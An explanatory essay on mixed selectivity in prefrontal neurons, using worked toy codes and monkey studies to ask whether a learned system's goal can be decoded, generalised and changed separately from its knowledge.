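# Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex and what it shows about goals in learned systems

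## What mixed selectivity is and what would make a goal separable

A neuron has mixed selectivity when its firing depends on several variables at once, such as the rule an animal is following, the picture in front of it and the movement it is about to make. Neuroscientists have studied mixed selectivity most closely in the prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that flexible behaviour depends on, but *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* (Johnston, Palmer and Freedman, 2020) lists primary sensory, decision-making and motor areas among the places where it occurs. Where most cells respond to mixtures of variables, it is hard to identify a group of neurons as the goal. This raises the question of whether an observer can distinguish what a learning system pursues from what it knows if the system has no goal module.

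People ask whether goals are separable in AI systems because nobody writes a goal into an artificial neural network. Training adjusts the strengths of a very large number of connections until the outputs score well, and any goal the network acquires is stored in the same connections as its knowledge of the world. An engineer who wants to check that goal, or change it without damaging the network's skills, needs the two to be separable somewhere in the network. They are unlikely to be separable in individual units, because each unit adds up signals from many others and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Mixing is therefore "almost unavoidable" once the inputs carry different signals, as Tye, Miller and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mixed selectivity*. *A geometric framework for understanding dynamic information integration in context-dependent computation* analyses a small recurrent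 network (one whose units feed back on each other) in which about 21.6% of the units responded to both the task rule and the stimulus.

The prefrontal cortex combines information about the current task with what *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* calls "overarching internal goals and expectations". Its cells have long been hard to label. Earl Miller, a neuroscientist at MIT who began recording from them in the 1990s, told Trafton in *Complex brain function depends on flexibility* that many "can't be classified in the traditional way of one message per neuron". *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) traces the term "mixed selectivity" to *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti, Barak and colleagues, 2013),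 which analysed prefrontal recordings from monkeys that memorised sequences of two pictures.

One learned system that keeps its current rule readable despite the mixing would show that this is possible, but not that any given network does the same. Brains and artificial networks also learn differently. Tye and colleagues note that a network trained for one task may form only the few mixtures that task requires. A large and varied set of mixtures is useful when a population must serve many tasks, or when its neurons lack the individually tailored error signals that backpropagation (the standard training method for artificial networks) supplies.

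"Goal" also has a narrow meaning in this literature. In the experiments, an animal learns through rewards, such as drops of liquid, that one rule determines the correct response in some trials and a different rule does in others. Goal information is whatever in the neural activity distinguishes which rule currently applies. It doesn't include a lasting aim such as getting the liquid. The monkey presumably wants the liquid under either rule, and a decoder can't detect a desire that never varies.

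### A rule, a picture and three neurons

In a simple example, a monkey sees one of two pictures, s = 0 or s = 1. Under rule r = 0, it should press a button for picture 1 and hold still for picture 0. Under rule r = 1, the responses swap. So the monkey should press when exactly one of r and s equals 1, a function called the exclusive-or. Suppose an experimenter records three neurons, n1, n2 and n3, whose firing rates in arbitrary units depend on r and s as follows.

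| Rule r | Picture s | n1 = r + s | n2 = 1 + r − s | n3 = r × s | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | hold still |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | press |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | press |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | hold still |

A neuron that fired at the rate r, whatever the picture, would have pure selectivity, because its firing would depend on only one task variable. n1 and n2 have linear mixed selectivity, because the firing of each is a weighted sum of the effects of several variables. For example, switching the rule from 0 to 1 raises n1 by one unit for either picture. n3 has nonlinear mixed selectivity, because no weighted sum of r and s reproduces its firing. Switching the rule from 0 to 1 doesn't change n3 when picture 0 is on the screen, but raises it by one unit when picture 1 is. Statisticians call this kind of dependence an interaction.

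Experimenters sort real neurons into these types by regression. In the usual procedure, as Tye and colleagues describe it, they fit a neuron's firing rate as a weighted sum of chosen variables. The neuron has pure selectivity if only one weight differs reliably from zero, and it mixes linearly if several do. If adding products of the variables improves the prediction on data left out of the fit, it mixes nonlinearly. The classification depends on which variables the experimenter chose. For example, Tye and colleagues note that a neuron that responds to both written and spoken praise can be described as mixing two variables or as purely selective for praise. Vaccari and colleagues add that some apparently pure neurons may be mixed neurons that nobody has tested in enough situations. The proportion of each type found in the prefrontal cortex therefore depends partly on the task, and estimates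 vary. *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex* reports "only limited nonlinear selectivity" in both of the areas it compares.

A population is category-free when the weights vary continuously from cell to cell, so that the response profiles form no distinct groups. Whether or not such groups exist, the rule is entangled at the unit level if single neurons carry it mixed with other variables. This is true in the table, where n1 = 1 and n2 = 1 each occur under both rules.

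Taken together, the two neurons settle the matter at once. Adding them cancels the picture, and

r = (n1 + n2 − 1) / 2.

Subtracting n2 from n1 cancels the rule and gives s = (n1 − n2 + 1) / 2. The rule can be read without error from the two neurons together, although neither is a rule neuron.

Neuroscientists describe a population's activity at a given moment as a single point in activity space, which has one axis for each neuron. With n1 and n2 as axes, the four conditions fall on the points (0,1), (1,0), (1,2) and (2,1), which form a square standing on one corner. Two purely selective neurons, one firing at r and the other at s, would give an upright square, so linear mixing has only rotated and enlarged it. Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) observe in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* that a linear decoder does equally well before and after a rotation.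 Pure selectivity may still use less energy, as Tye and colleagues report, because firing rates cannot go below zero.

A linear decoder is trained to report one variable by comparing a weighted sum of neural activities with a threshold. This is equivalent to drawing a flat boundary in the activity space (a line, a plane or its counterpart in more dimensions) and checking which side a point lies on. The retina already contains all the information an observer needs to recognise a face, but extracting it takes the whole visual system. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016), in *Why neurons mix*, therefore look for a measure of what later circuits could plausibly use. They choose the linear decoder because one unit of an artificial network can implement it, and they call this measure conservative. A more powerful decoder might find the rule almost anywhere, including in activity from which the brain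 would need much more processing to extract it.

### What the third neuron buys

Besides registering the rule, the monkey has to press or hold still, and a linear decoder working from n1 and n2 cannot determine which response is correct. The two conditions that call for pressing sit at (1,0) and (1,2), and the two that call for holding still sit at (0,1) and (2,1). Both pairs have the same midpoint, (1,1). A weighted sum's value at a midpoint is the average of its values at the two ends. If the sum were above the threshold at both pressing points and below it at the other two, it would have to be both above and below the threshold at (1,1), so no choice of weights can separate the two responses.

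Adding n3 makes the two pressing conditions separable from the other two. The weighted sum n1 − 2 × n3 equals 1 in the pressing conditions and 0 in the others, so a threshold at one half gives the right response every time. Geometrically, n3 lifts the point for rule 1 and picture 1 off the plane that held the other three, turning the flat square into a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners. A plane can separate any two corners of a tetrahedron from the other two.

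The dimensionality of a set of activity patterns is the number of axes needed to place them all, which is two for the square and three for the tetrahedron. (Fusi and colleagues also use a count that includes the decoder's threshold as an extra degree of freedom, so the maximum for four conditions becomes four instead of three.) Perich (2026), in *Dimensionality*, distinguishes the number of neurons recorded, the number of axes needed to contain the activity, and the number of directions in which one can move along the possibly curved surface where the activity lies. For cells that track position in the rat's entorhinal cortex, these numbers are more than a hundred, about six, and two. In studies of mixed selectivity, dimensionality usually means the second.

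Pure and linear mixed neurons cannot raise this count above the number of variables, however many an experimenter records. Nonlinear mixed neurons can, if they differ in which combinations they respond to. A thousand copies of n3 would together add only one dimension. Twenty two-valued variables define 2 to the power 20 conditions, just over a million. Linear mixing would place these conditions in twenty dimensions. Separating them in every possible way would take about as many dimensions, and at least as many neurons, as there are conditions. Tye and colleagues conclude that a brain cannot mix all variables together and must select which to combine.

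Bernardi and colleagues use shattering dimensionality to measure how much a simple decoder can read out from a population. They train a separate linear decoder on every split of the conditions into two equal groups and average the accuracies. Four conditions allow three splits (by rule, by picture and by exclusive-or), and eight allow 35. A linear decoder succeeds on all three splits in the tetrahedron but fails only on exclusive-or in the square.

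None of this involves storing more variables than there are neurons, which language models also appear to do by giving features overlapping directions. This is called superposition.

### A code that can be read and not reused

High dimensionality alone is a poor guide to whether a goal is separable, as a different code for the same task shows. Suppose there are four neurons, a, b, c and d, one for each row of the table from the top. Each fires at rate 1 in its own condition and is otherwise silent. Each neuron's firing depends on a conjunction of rule and picture (d, for example, equals r × s), so these are nonlinear mixed neurons, even though they may look extremely specialised. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* treats the so-called grandmother cell, which responds to only one combination of features, as a case of nonlinear mixed selectivity.

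The rule is easy to read from this code because r = c + d. The correct response is easy to read too, since the monkey should press when b + c = 1. The shattering dimensionality is also as high as possible. But a decoder trained to read the rule only on trials with picture 0 performs at chance on picture 1. During training, a fires under rule 0, c fires under rule 1, and b and d never fire, so the decoder learns to compare c with a and gives b and d no weight. With picture 1, a and c are silent under both rules, so the decoder can't tell the rules apart. Learning how the code represents rule 1 with picture 0 doesn't help it recognize rule 1 with picture 1.

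The same exercise with n1 and n2 gives a different result. With picture 0 on the screen, rule 0 is at (0,1) and rule 1 is at (1,2), and the boundary halfway between them is the line n1 + n2 = 2. With picture 1, which the decoder wasn't trained on, the sum is 1 under rule 0 and 3 under rule 1, so the decoder identifies both rules correctly.

Bernardi and colleagues argue that a code can be both reusable, like the square, and versatile, like the tetrahedron, and their simulations show a wide range of distorted squares that are both. The three-neuron code is one of these, provided its nonlinear mixing is moderate. If n3 fires at g × r × s, where g sets how strongly this nonlinear neuron responds, a rule decoder trained only on picture 1 compares n1 + n2 + g × n3 with a threshold of 2 + g²/2. On picture 0 that sum is 1 under rule 0 and 3 under rule 1, so the decoder carries over as long as g²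 is less than 2, or g is below about 1.4. At g = 1, the value in the table, the response and the reusable rule can both be decoded. At g = 2 the threshold is 4, so on picture 0 the decoder outputs rule 0 whatever the rule and is right half the time.

### Three tests for a separable goal

We can now distinguish three claims that are easily confused, and the experiments on goal information differ in which of them they can support.

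A variable is decodable when a linear decoder recovers it above chance on held-out trials, meaning trials not used to train the decoder. The test needs held-out trials because neurons are noisy. Fusi and colleagues point out that noise pushes the points of a flat square out of their plane, so a decoder will often appear to solve the exclusive-or on its training trials and then fail on new ones. The rule is decodable in both the square code and the code with one neuron per condition.

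A variable is in an abstract format when a decoder trained to read it under some conditions also works under conditions left out of its training, which is called cross-condition generalisation. Bernardi and colleagues introduced this definition, which is stricter than decodability because it isn't enough for the decoder to work on new trials of familiar conditions. The square code meets the definition, but the code with one neuron per condition does not. In recordings from one part of monkeys' prefrontal cortex, Bernardi and colleagues found that a decoder could read the current context well just after a picture appeared, but did not generalise to new conditions. Training can make a decodable variable abstract. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* describes a decoder for context that, late in learning, transferred from one set of stimuli to another.

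"Abstract" is a stronger term than the definition supports. The conditions are new to the decoder, but the monkey has usually met all of them many times. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge this, and they treat the decoder's success on its new conditions as a proxy for the monkey's success on conditions it hasn't met.

A goal signal is functionally separable when someone can change it without changing the rest, and behaviour then changes as predicted. The square code suggests this is possible. Adding the vector (1,1) to the activity of n1 and n2 turns each pattern for rule 0 into the pattern for rule 1 with the same picture, so (0,1) becomes (1,2) and (1,0) becomes (2,1). The picture's readout stays the same because it depends on n1 − n2. The rule's direction in activity space is at right angles to the picture's direction, (1,−1). A set of directions that carries one kind of information in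 this way is called a subspace. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language software uses to represent words, have a similar regularity. Bernardi and colleagues cite the well-known example in which the step from "king" to "queen" equals the step from "man" to "woman".

No such vector exists for the code with one neuron per condition. Switching from rule 0 to rule 1 requires silencing a and activating c when picture 0 is shown, but silencing b and activating d when picture 1 is shown. If an experimenter applies the change for picture 0 while picture 1 is on the screen, b keeps firing, c starts firing, and a goes to −1, an impossible firing rate. The rule decoder c + d then gives 1, which indicates rule 1. But the response readout b + c gives 2, well on the side of pressing, when rule 1 requires the monkey to hold still. An experimenter who checked only the decoder would wrongly conclude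 that the change had worked.

Even in the favourable code, it matters where the experimenter makes the change. Adding a fixed vector to a set of activities moves any weighted sum of them by the same amount whichever picture is on the screen. Switching the rule has to make pressing more likely for one picture and less likely for the other, so adding a fixed vector can't do this if the response is a weighted sum of the same neurons the experimenter changes. There has to be a nonlinear step between those neurons and the response. In the example, n3 can be that step if it receives input from n1 and fires by however much n1 exceeds 1, which reproduces its column in the table. Suppose the experimenter adds (1,1) to n1 and n2 before n3 responds. With picture 1, the activity moves from (1,0) to (2,1), n3 rises to 1, n1 − 2 × n3 drops from 1 to 0, and the monkey correctly holds still. If n3 is fixed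 at zero, the same change raises the sum to 2 and the monkey presses.

Abstract format does not guarantee functional separability either. Suppose the example included a fourth neuron that fires at exactly r and has no connection to anything that moves the hand. A decoder could read the rule from it perfectly, for familiar and unfamiliar pictures alike, but raising or lowering its firing rate would not change the monkey's behavior. Recordings alone cannot distinguish this neuron from the signal that controls the response, so researchers have to intervene on the activity to tell them apart.

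## Recognition or recall: reading the task from 237 prefrontal neurons

Warden and Miller (2010), in *Task-Dependent Changes in Short-Term Memory in the Prefrontal Cortex*, trained two monkeys on two memory tasks. On every trial the monkey saw two objects, one after the other, and had to remember both and their order. In the recognition task, it then watched for a matching sequence and released a bar when it saw one. In the recall task, it saw an array of objects and had to look at the two remembered ones in their original order. Both tasks made the same demand on memory, so a difference in neural activity before the test probably reflects what the monkey was about to do with the memory. The task, recognition or recall, is the goal information here, like the rule r in the three-neuron example.

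The experimenters recorded 222 neurons during recognition, 177 during recall, and 248 while the monkeys switched between blocks of the two. The switching sessions matter most because they show each neuron's activity under both tasks. Most neurons encoded the task as well as the objects. The task also changed how strongly the neurons encoded each object, with the first encoded more strongly in recall and the second more strongly in recognition. This is nonlinear mixing, since adding a fixed amount of firing for "recall" can't make a neuron more sensitive to one object and less sensitive to another. Warden and Miller (2007), in *The Representation of Multiple Objects in Prefrontal Neuronal Delay Activity*, had already found that the activity of most neurons depended on the identity of both objects.

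Both researchers then joined a group of theorists to reanalyse the switching recordings in a 2013 paper by Rigotti and colleagues. The analysis used 237 neurons. Each sequence consisted of two different objects from a set of four, so there were 4 × 3 = 12 possible sequences, or 24 conditions across the two tasks.

Two of the neurons show why mixed neurons are hard to label. One fired when object C came first in the sequence, and it fired more in recognition than in recall. The other fired mostly when object A or D came second, but only if C had come first and only in recall. If the second neuron fires, an observer can infer that the monkey is in a recall block. Its silence is much less informative, because it is silent in all 12 recognition conditions and in most of the recall conditions. The first neuron responds to C in both tasks, so a moderate firing rate leaves the task uncertain. Fusi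 and colleagues write that a mixed neuron "doesn't mean anything by itself", and that only the activity of other neurons resolves the ambiguity.

### Removing every neuron's preference

Rigotti and colleagues showed that a decoder could tell recall from recognition trials even when no neuron fired more, on average, in one task than in the other. For every neuron, they equalised the average firing in the two tasks but kept the differences between individual conditions. The decoder therefore did not need to add up small average preferences across neurons. Its accuracy rose as the trial went on and the monkey had more objects to remember.

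The neuron n3 from the earlier example shows how this is possible. It fires at r × s, so its average is 0 under rule 0 and ½ under rule 1. Suppose we add ½ to its firing on every rule-0 trial. Its rate is now ½ for both pictures under rule 0, but under rule 1 it is still 0 for picture 0 and 1 for picture 1. Both averages are ½, so a survey of average preferences would list the neuron as having no preference between the rules. But when picture 1 is on the screen, a higher rate means rule 1, and when picture 0 is on the screen, a lower rate means rule 1. Any other neuron that distinguishes the pictures is enough to tell which one is on the screen.

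This also helps explain the improvement over the trial. Before the first object appears, there are only two conditions, recall and recognition, and equalising the averages removes the only difference between them. There are eight conditions after the first object and 24 after the second. With each object, a neuron has more ways to respond differently in the two tasks while keeping the same average response in both.

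Equalising the averages does limit a single linear decoder. It moves the centre of the 12 recall points in activity space onto the centre of the 12 recognition points, so no linear decoder can classify all 24 conditions correctly, for the same reason that none could solve the exclusive-or from n1 and n2. If the points are otherwise as spread out as they can be, a linear decoder can still classify 23 of them correctly. By the same reasoning, it can classify at most seven of the eight conditions when the monkey has seen one object, and one of the two before it has seen any. A two-step decoder can avoid this limit by first identifying which of the 24 conditions has occurred, using one linear readout per condition, and then looking up the task for that condition.

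After this manipulation, a search for a network's goal that checks units one at a time for higher activity under goal 1 than under goal 2 can find nothing, even though the population distinguishes the goals almost perfectly. The equalised neurons are artificial, though. The real ones often did have average preferences, and a brain area that receives their output could use them. Rigotti and colleagues showed that a decoder doesn't need the preferences, which leaves open whether the monkey's brain does.

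### Counting what a decoder can do

The trick with n3 works only if the neurons mix nonlinearly, which raises dimensionality. Counting the axes along which activity varies doesn't measure dimensionality in real recordings, because noise adds variation along every axis, so even a population of purely selective cells seems to fill the whole space.

Rigotti and colleagues therefore estimated dimensionality from what a linear decoder could achieve. Their procedure starts from a labelling, meaning an assignment of 0 or 1 to each of the 24 conditions. The labels needn't correspond to anything sensible. One labelling might assign 1 to "A then B in recall", "D then C in recognition" and nine other unrelated conditions. A linear decoder then learns to report the labels, and the labelling counts as implementable if the decoder is accurate enough on trials left out of the training. If Nc is the number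 of implementable labellings, the estimate of dimensionality is

d = log₂ Nc.

There are 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 ways to label 24 conditions with two classes. If a decoder can implement all of them, d is 24, the maximum when the decoder's threshold counts as one dimension.

The formula is exact at the maximum and looser below it. The four corners of the tetrahedron allow all 2⁴ = 16 labellings, which gives d = 4. The flat square allows 14, because a line can produce every labelling except the exclusive-or and its mirror image. That gives d = 3.8, although the square and the threshold together account for only three dimensions. Noise lowers the estimate, because a decoder that separates two groups by a narrow margin will often fail on held-out trials. d is best treated as a logarithmic measure of how many distinctions a simple decoder could make.

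The estimated dimensionality of the prefrontal activity rose to 24 as the analysis included more neurons. For a simulated population of purely selective cells, it stayed below eight. Such a population can't exceed eight dimensions because it has only a few kinds of cells. Cells that respond only to the task need one axis. Cells that respond only to the first object need three, since three numbers are enough to distinguish four objects relative to their average. Cells for the second object need another three, and the threshold adds one. Cells that mix these variables linearly have the same limit, so the remaining 16 dimensions must come from neurons that respond nonlinearly to combinations.

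Rigotti and colleagues concluded that mixed selectivity gives the brain a large repertoire of responses. A neuron that receives input from this population could learn any yes-or-no response to the 24 conditions by adjusting only its input weights. With purely selective inputs, it could learn only a small fraction of these responses.

### Why decoding the task is cheap

The same result weakens the inference from "we can decode the task" to "the population represents the task". At full dimensionality, a linear decoder can recover all 16,777,216 two-way labellings of the 24 conditions, including recognition versus recall. There are 1,352,078 ways to divide the conditions into two groups of 12, and the division by task is no more decodable in principle than a random one. Decoding the task from such a population shows that the 24 activity patterns are sufficiently distinct, which would be true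 whether or not the brain treated the task as a variable in its own right.

A decoder could also read the task from a population of pure cells, since some of them respond only to the task. Successful decoding therefore can't show whether the task has its own dedicated neurons or is represented no differently from any arbitrary grouping of conditions. Telling these apart requires a test that arbitrary groupings fail. One candidate is cross-condition generalisation, which later experiments in monkeys tested. Another is to compare how many neurons a decoder needs for the task and for arbitrary groupings.

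Simulations support the view that mixed selectivity, and the decodability that comes with it, arises easily. *Reservoir Computing Properties of Neural Dynamics in Prefrontal Cortex* describes a reservoir network, a recurrent network whose internal connections are random and fixed, so that training changes only the readout weights. Averaged over 30 simulations, 99.9% of the network's 1,000 units responded to combinations of the choice and the phase of the task. Experimenters had also found that neurons selective for an animal's choice had related activity, which suggests that the cortex contains dedicated pools of cells for each choice. In *Randomly connected networks generate emergent selectivity and predict decoding properties*, Sederberg and Nemenman (2020) used a randomly connected network of excitatory and inhibitory units with no such pools. It reproduced the selectivity of single cells,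 the correlations between pairs, and the accuracy with which each type of cell predicted the choice.

Lindsay, Rigotti and colleagues (2014), in *Hebbian-inspired rewiring of a random network replicates pattern of selectivity*, reanalyzed Warden and Miller's prefrontal recordings and found that models in which each cell receives fixed random inputs explain only part of the mixing. The models match the recordings better when their connections change according to a Hebbian rule, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together. So experience probably shapes the mixtures, but this doesn't show that the task has a privileged place among them.

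A decoder also has an advantage over any brain area, because the experimenter trains it on trials with the correct labels. *Persistent Activity During Working Memory From Front to Back*, a review of short-term memory research, raises the possibility that neuroscientists have yet to discover how other areas demix the prefrontal response. The review also suggests that the population may not encode straightforward task variables at all, or that its responses may change during a recording session.

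### A population assembled from many sessions

The experimenters recorded a few of the 237 neurons in each session and pooled them afterwards. To build one artificial trial of, say, "C then A in recall", an analyst takes each neuron's response on a trial of that kind from its own session and puts the responses side by side. This preserves each neuron's average response to each condition, which is what the points in activity space represent, but it loses any fluctuations that neurons share from trial to trial.

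Shared fluctuations can make decoding harder or easier. If the activity of many neurons rises and falls together because the monkey's alertness varies, adding more neurons doesn't average the fluctuation away, and a labelling that depends on fine differences will fail. The fluctuation does no harm if it runs in a direction the decoder can ignore. The pooled data can't show which case applies, so the estimate of 24 describes how the neurons would perform if their noise were independent.

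Rigotti and colleagues also needed more neurons than they had recorded, so they built their largest populations by resampling, which generates additional model neurons from the recorded ones. This assumes that the unrecorded cells resemble the recorded ones. It also lets the analyst average out as much independent noise as they want, so even a weak nonlinear response becomes reliable in a large enough population. Full dimensionality is therefore a reasonable extrapolation about what a large prefrontal population could support, but a less secure claim about what 237 neurons do on a single trial.

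The trials for each task were also grouped in blocks, so a neuron whose firing drifts slowly during a session may appear to prefer one task. Alternating the blocks reduces this problem, and equalising each neuron's average removes the simplest kind of drift, which adds the same amount of firing whatever the objects are.

### When the monkey makes a mistake

Error trials link dimensionality to behaviour. Rigotti and colleagues compared correct and incorrect trials using 121 neurons and the recall task alone, which has 12 conditions and so a maximum dimensionality of 12. The estimated dimensionality was high on correct trials and collapsed on error trials, but even then a decoder could recover the identity of both objects. The monkey's prefrontal cortex apparently still held the two objects but had lost the richer set of combinations. Further analysis attributed the loss to the nonlinear part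 of the neurons' responses, while the linear part was similar on correct and incorrect trials.

The collapse in dimensionality is striking because measuring how well the neurons encode each object would not have revealed it. It suggests that the combinations are useful to the monkey, perhaps because the next processing stage needs them to turn a remembered sequence into two eye movements. But this is a correlation. The collapse might cause the error, or a lapse of attention might cause both. The errors may also differ, with the monkey reversing the order on one trial and forgetting which block it is in on another. If the nonlinear responses are disturbed differently each time, pooling the trials would blur them together and lower the estimated dimensionality further than it fell on any single trial.

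The result also doesn't directly bear on goal information. All the error trials come from the recall task, so the task never varied, and the analysis can't show whether the activity that distinguishes recall from recognition weakened when the monkey failed. The finding also doesn't imply that higher dimensionality is always better for performance, because in other recordings dimensionality fell as monkeys mastered a rule.

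### Fragile or robust?

Rigotti and colleagues suggested that nonlinear mixing is the fragile part of the code, which would explain why it disappears first. A cell that fires for "C, then A, in recall" depends on several inputs, and a disturbance in any of them changes its response, whereas a cell that responds to C alone depends on only one. On this view, mixing makes the brain more flexible but also more sensitive to noise.

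Johnston and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compare codes for stimuli with K features, each of which can take n values. In a code of order O, each neuron responds to only one combination of O feature values, and every such combination has a neuron. Order 1 is pure selectivity, and order K is full mixing. They group linear mixing with pure selectivity. They measure a code's energy by the sum of the squared firing rates, and its robustness by the distance between the two activity patterns that are easiest to confuse. An ideal decoder makes a mistake only if noise moves the activity more than half that distance towards the wrong pattern.

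The rule and the picture are an example with K = 2 and n = 2. The pure code has one neuron for each rule and one for each picture. Two of its four neurons fire at rate 1 in every condition, so the energy is 2. Changing the picture turns one neuron off and another on, so the squared distance between the two patterns is 2. The fully mixed code has one neuron per condition, like the neurons a, b, c and d described earlier. Only one neuron fires in each condition, so the energy is 1. Changing the picture still turns one neuron off and another on, so the squared distance is again 2, with half the energy. If we raise the mixed code's firing rates until the energies match, its squared distance is twice that of the pure code.

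The general expression is short. A code of order O has energy C(K, O), the number of ways to choose O features from K. Changing one feature affects only the neurons whose combination includes that feature, and the squared minimum distance is 2 × C(K−1, O−1). Dividing the second by the first gives

squared distance / energy = 2O / K.

The ratio of squared distance to energy grows with every step of mixing. The monkeys' task has three features (the task, the first object and the second object), so full mixing triples the squared distance for the same energy. The gain in accuracy is much larger, because the chance of a random disturbance falls steeply with its size. In the simulations and estimates by Johnston and colleagues, pure codes produced several orders of magnitude more errors than the best mixed code when the signal was strong relative to the noise.

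A code whose neurons each mix O of K features, with n values per feature, needs C(K, O) × n^O neurons. For six features with ten values each, that is 60 neurons in the pure code and a million in the fully mixed one. Neurons use energy even when they are silent. When Johnston and colleagues account for this energy, the best code usually lies between the extremes, and they predict less mixing where the brain has to represent each feature finely.

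The disagreement with the 2013 paper is largely about where the noise enters. Johnston and colleagues mostly add noise to every neuron's output, after the neurons have combined their inputs. Mixing helps there because it spreads the patterns apart. The fragility argument concerns noise in the inputs, which Johnston and colleagues also examined. Input noise that shifts a feature to a neighbouring value harms all codes equally, and no code can correct it. Input noise that can replace a feature with any other value can produce more errors in some of the more mixed codes, although in many cases these codes still perform better overall because they resist output noise. An error trial in which the monkey's attention lapses may well involve this second kind of input noise, so the two arguments are compatible.

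How much mixing helps in reading a goal out of a population depends on the decoder. Johnston and colleagues report that mixed codes also help when a decoder reads out only one feature, such as the rule, but they show this for a maximum likelihood decoder, which compares the activity with every possible pattern and picks the most probable. Mixing doesn't help a linear decoder in the example with two rules and two pictures. At equal energy, the flat boundary that best separates the two rules is equally far from the nearest patterns in the mixed and pure codes. The mixed code puts extra distance between individual conditions, but a single weighted sum that groups them by rule can't use it.

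Full mixing also has a drawback that matters more for reusing a goal signal. In a fully mixed code, every pattern is equally far from every other, so the activity for "rule 1, picture 0" is no closer to "rule 1, picture 1" than to anything else. Johnston and colleagues acknowledge that such a code may be hard to learn and to generalise from. With this code, the rule decoder fell to chance on the other picture. Intermediate mixing avoids this problem by keeping similar conditions close together.

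Johnston and colleagues also looked for mixing in a task it wouldn't help with. They used recordings from the lateral intraparietal area, a parietal region involved in eye movements and visual decisions. Monkeys sorted moving dots into two categories and remembered the category, and on some trials they also made an eye movement unrelated to it. Nothing the monkeys had to do depended on the combination of the two. Of 61 neurons, 40 responded to at least one of the two variables on its own, and 31 responded to at least one combination. Johnston and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the brain uses mixing for reliability. It could also be a by-product of wiring, since random networks mix readily. Either way, the presence of mixed neurons isn't evidence that the animal needs the combination.

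The balance between mixed and pure selectivity can shift from moment to moment. In bats, neurons that track head direction tend towards mixed selectivity during rapid manoeuvres, when there is little time to average out noise, and towards pure selectivity on long, steady flights. Johnston and colleagues cite this finding by another group as support for the idea that the best code depends on the conditions.

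### Prefrontal and parietal cortex compared

If mixing serves flexible behaviour, it should be more common in the prefrontal cortex than in areas with more specialised roles, and it should weaken on error trials. Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested both predictions in *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*. Two monkeys saw a white square, waited three seconds, and saw a second square. If the locations matched, they had to keep their eyes still; otherwise, they had to look at the second square. The researchers asked whether a neuron's preference for a location changed between the first square, which the monkey had to store, and the second, which it had to compare with the stored one. Whether a square must be stored or compared is a modest form of goal information, although the overall rule never changed.

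Of 404 prefrontal neurons, 35 (8.7%) showed such an interaction, compared with 29 of 654 parietal neurons (4.4%). The difference remained when Dang and colleagues matched the two samples for how strongly the neurons responded to single variables. The test had a 5% significance level, so about 20 of the prefrontal neurons and 33 of the parietal ones would pass it by chance if none mixed nonlinearly. The parietal count is therefore indistinguishable from no mixing, and the prefrontal count is slightly above chance.

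Nonlinear mixing increased during a session, more in the prefrontal cortex than in the parietal cortex, as the monkeys became familiar with the location that the non-matching squares always occupied that day. However, it was no lower on error trials than on correct ones. The F statistic for the interaction, which compares the variation that the interaction accounts for with the variation left over, averaged 0.95 in the prefrontal cortex on correct trials and 0.96 on errors. Dang and colleagues caution that mixing was too rare to leave much room for a decline, and that there were fewer error trials to analyse. An F statistic averages about 1 when there is no interaction, so there was little or no mixing to lose even on correct trials, and the result isn't strong evidence against the 2013 finding.

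They also checked whether neurons combined the location of the stimulus with the reward at the end of the trial. Neurons in both areas responded to reward, but combinations of reward and location were about as rare as chance would predict. Dang and colleagues suggest that the brain has less use for such combinations because the animal always wants the reward, however it obtains it, so the brain only needs to distinguish reward from no reward. If so, the current rule may be more mixed with the stimuli than the lasting goal behind it is, but a near-chance result in one task is weak evidence for that.

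The two studies differ in method as well as in outcome. Dang and colleagues tested one neuron at a time, often with few trials, which misses interactions that are weak in each cell. Rigotti and colleagues counted the labellings that a whole population supports, and resampling to larger populations makes weak interactions add up. Many prefrontal neurons could therefore have a small nonlinear component that fails a significance test but still contributes to high dimensionality. The monkeys that switched between recognition and recall also had to keep 24 combinations apart under two sets of instructions, while the monkeys comparing squares followed a single rule throughout.

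## How the current rule decides which evidence counts

A rule changes what an animal does with the same evidence. In the memory tasks, a decoder could read the task from prefrontal activity, but the recordings did not show how the task affects the other signals there. Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*. Two monkeys, A and F, watched a field of moving red and green dots for three quarters of a second. Under one rule they had to judge whether the dots moved mostly left or mostly right, and under the other whether they were mostly red or mostly green. They answered by looking at one of two targets. The shape and colour of the point they fixed their gaze on indicated which rule, or "context", applied.

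The strengths of the motion and colour varied independently, so on many trials the two features indicated different targets. Both monkeys learned to follow the relevant feature. Over 163,187 trials, monkey A's choices depended strongly on the relevant feature and only weakly on the other.

No weighted sum of motion, colour and context can produce this behaviour. When the two features point to different targets, switching the context reverses the correct choice, as switching the rule did in the exclusive-or. The rule must therefore act on the evidence through a nonlinear step, and researchers disagree about where that step occurs.

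### Four axes from mixed neurons

Mante and colleagues recorded from the frontal eye field, a prefrontal area that helps select eye movements, and from the cortex around it. They analysed 388 single neurons and 1,014 multi-units (the combined spikes of neighbouring cells that could not be separated in the recording), most recorded in separate sessions and pooled afterwards. The activity of individual units reflected a mixture of the upcoming choice, the context, and the strength of the motion and the colour.

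To separate these variables, the researchers first reduced noise by keeping only the 12 directions in activity space along which activity varied most. They then fitted each unit's firing rate as a weighted sum of choice, motion, colour and context. Each variable has one weight per unit, and together those weights define a direction in activity space. Finally, the researchers adjusted the four directions to be at right angles to one another, which gave one axis per variable. Reading a variable from its axis means taking a weighted sum of activity across all the units, as n1 + n2 did for the rule.

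The analysis sets the axes at right angles, so the angles aren't evidence that the brain keeps the variables apart. The evidence is how much signal remains on each axis after the adjustment. In monkey A, clear signals remained on all four axes. In monkey F, the weights for colour and choice were so strongly correlated that little signal was left on the colour axis.

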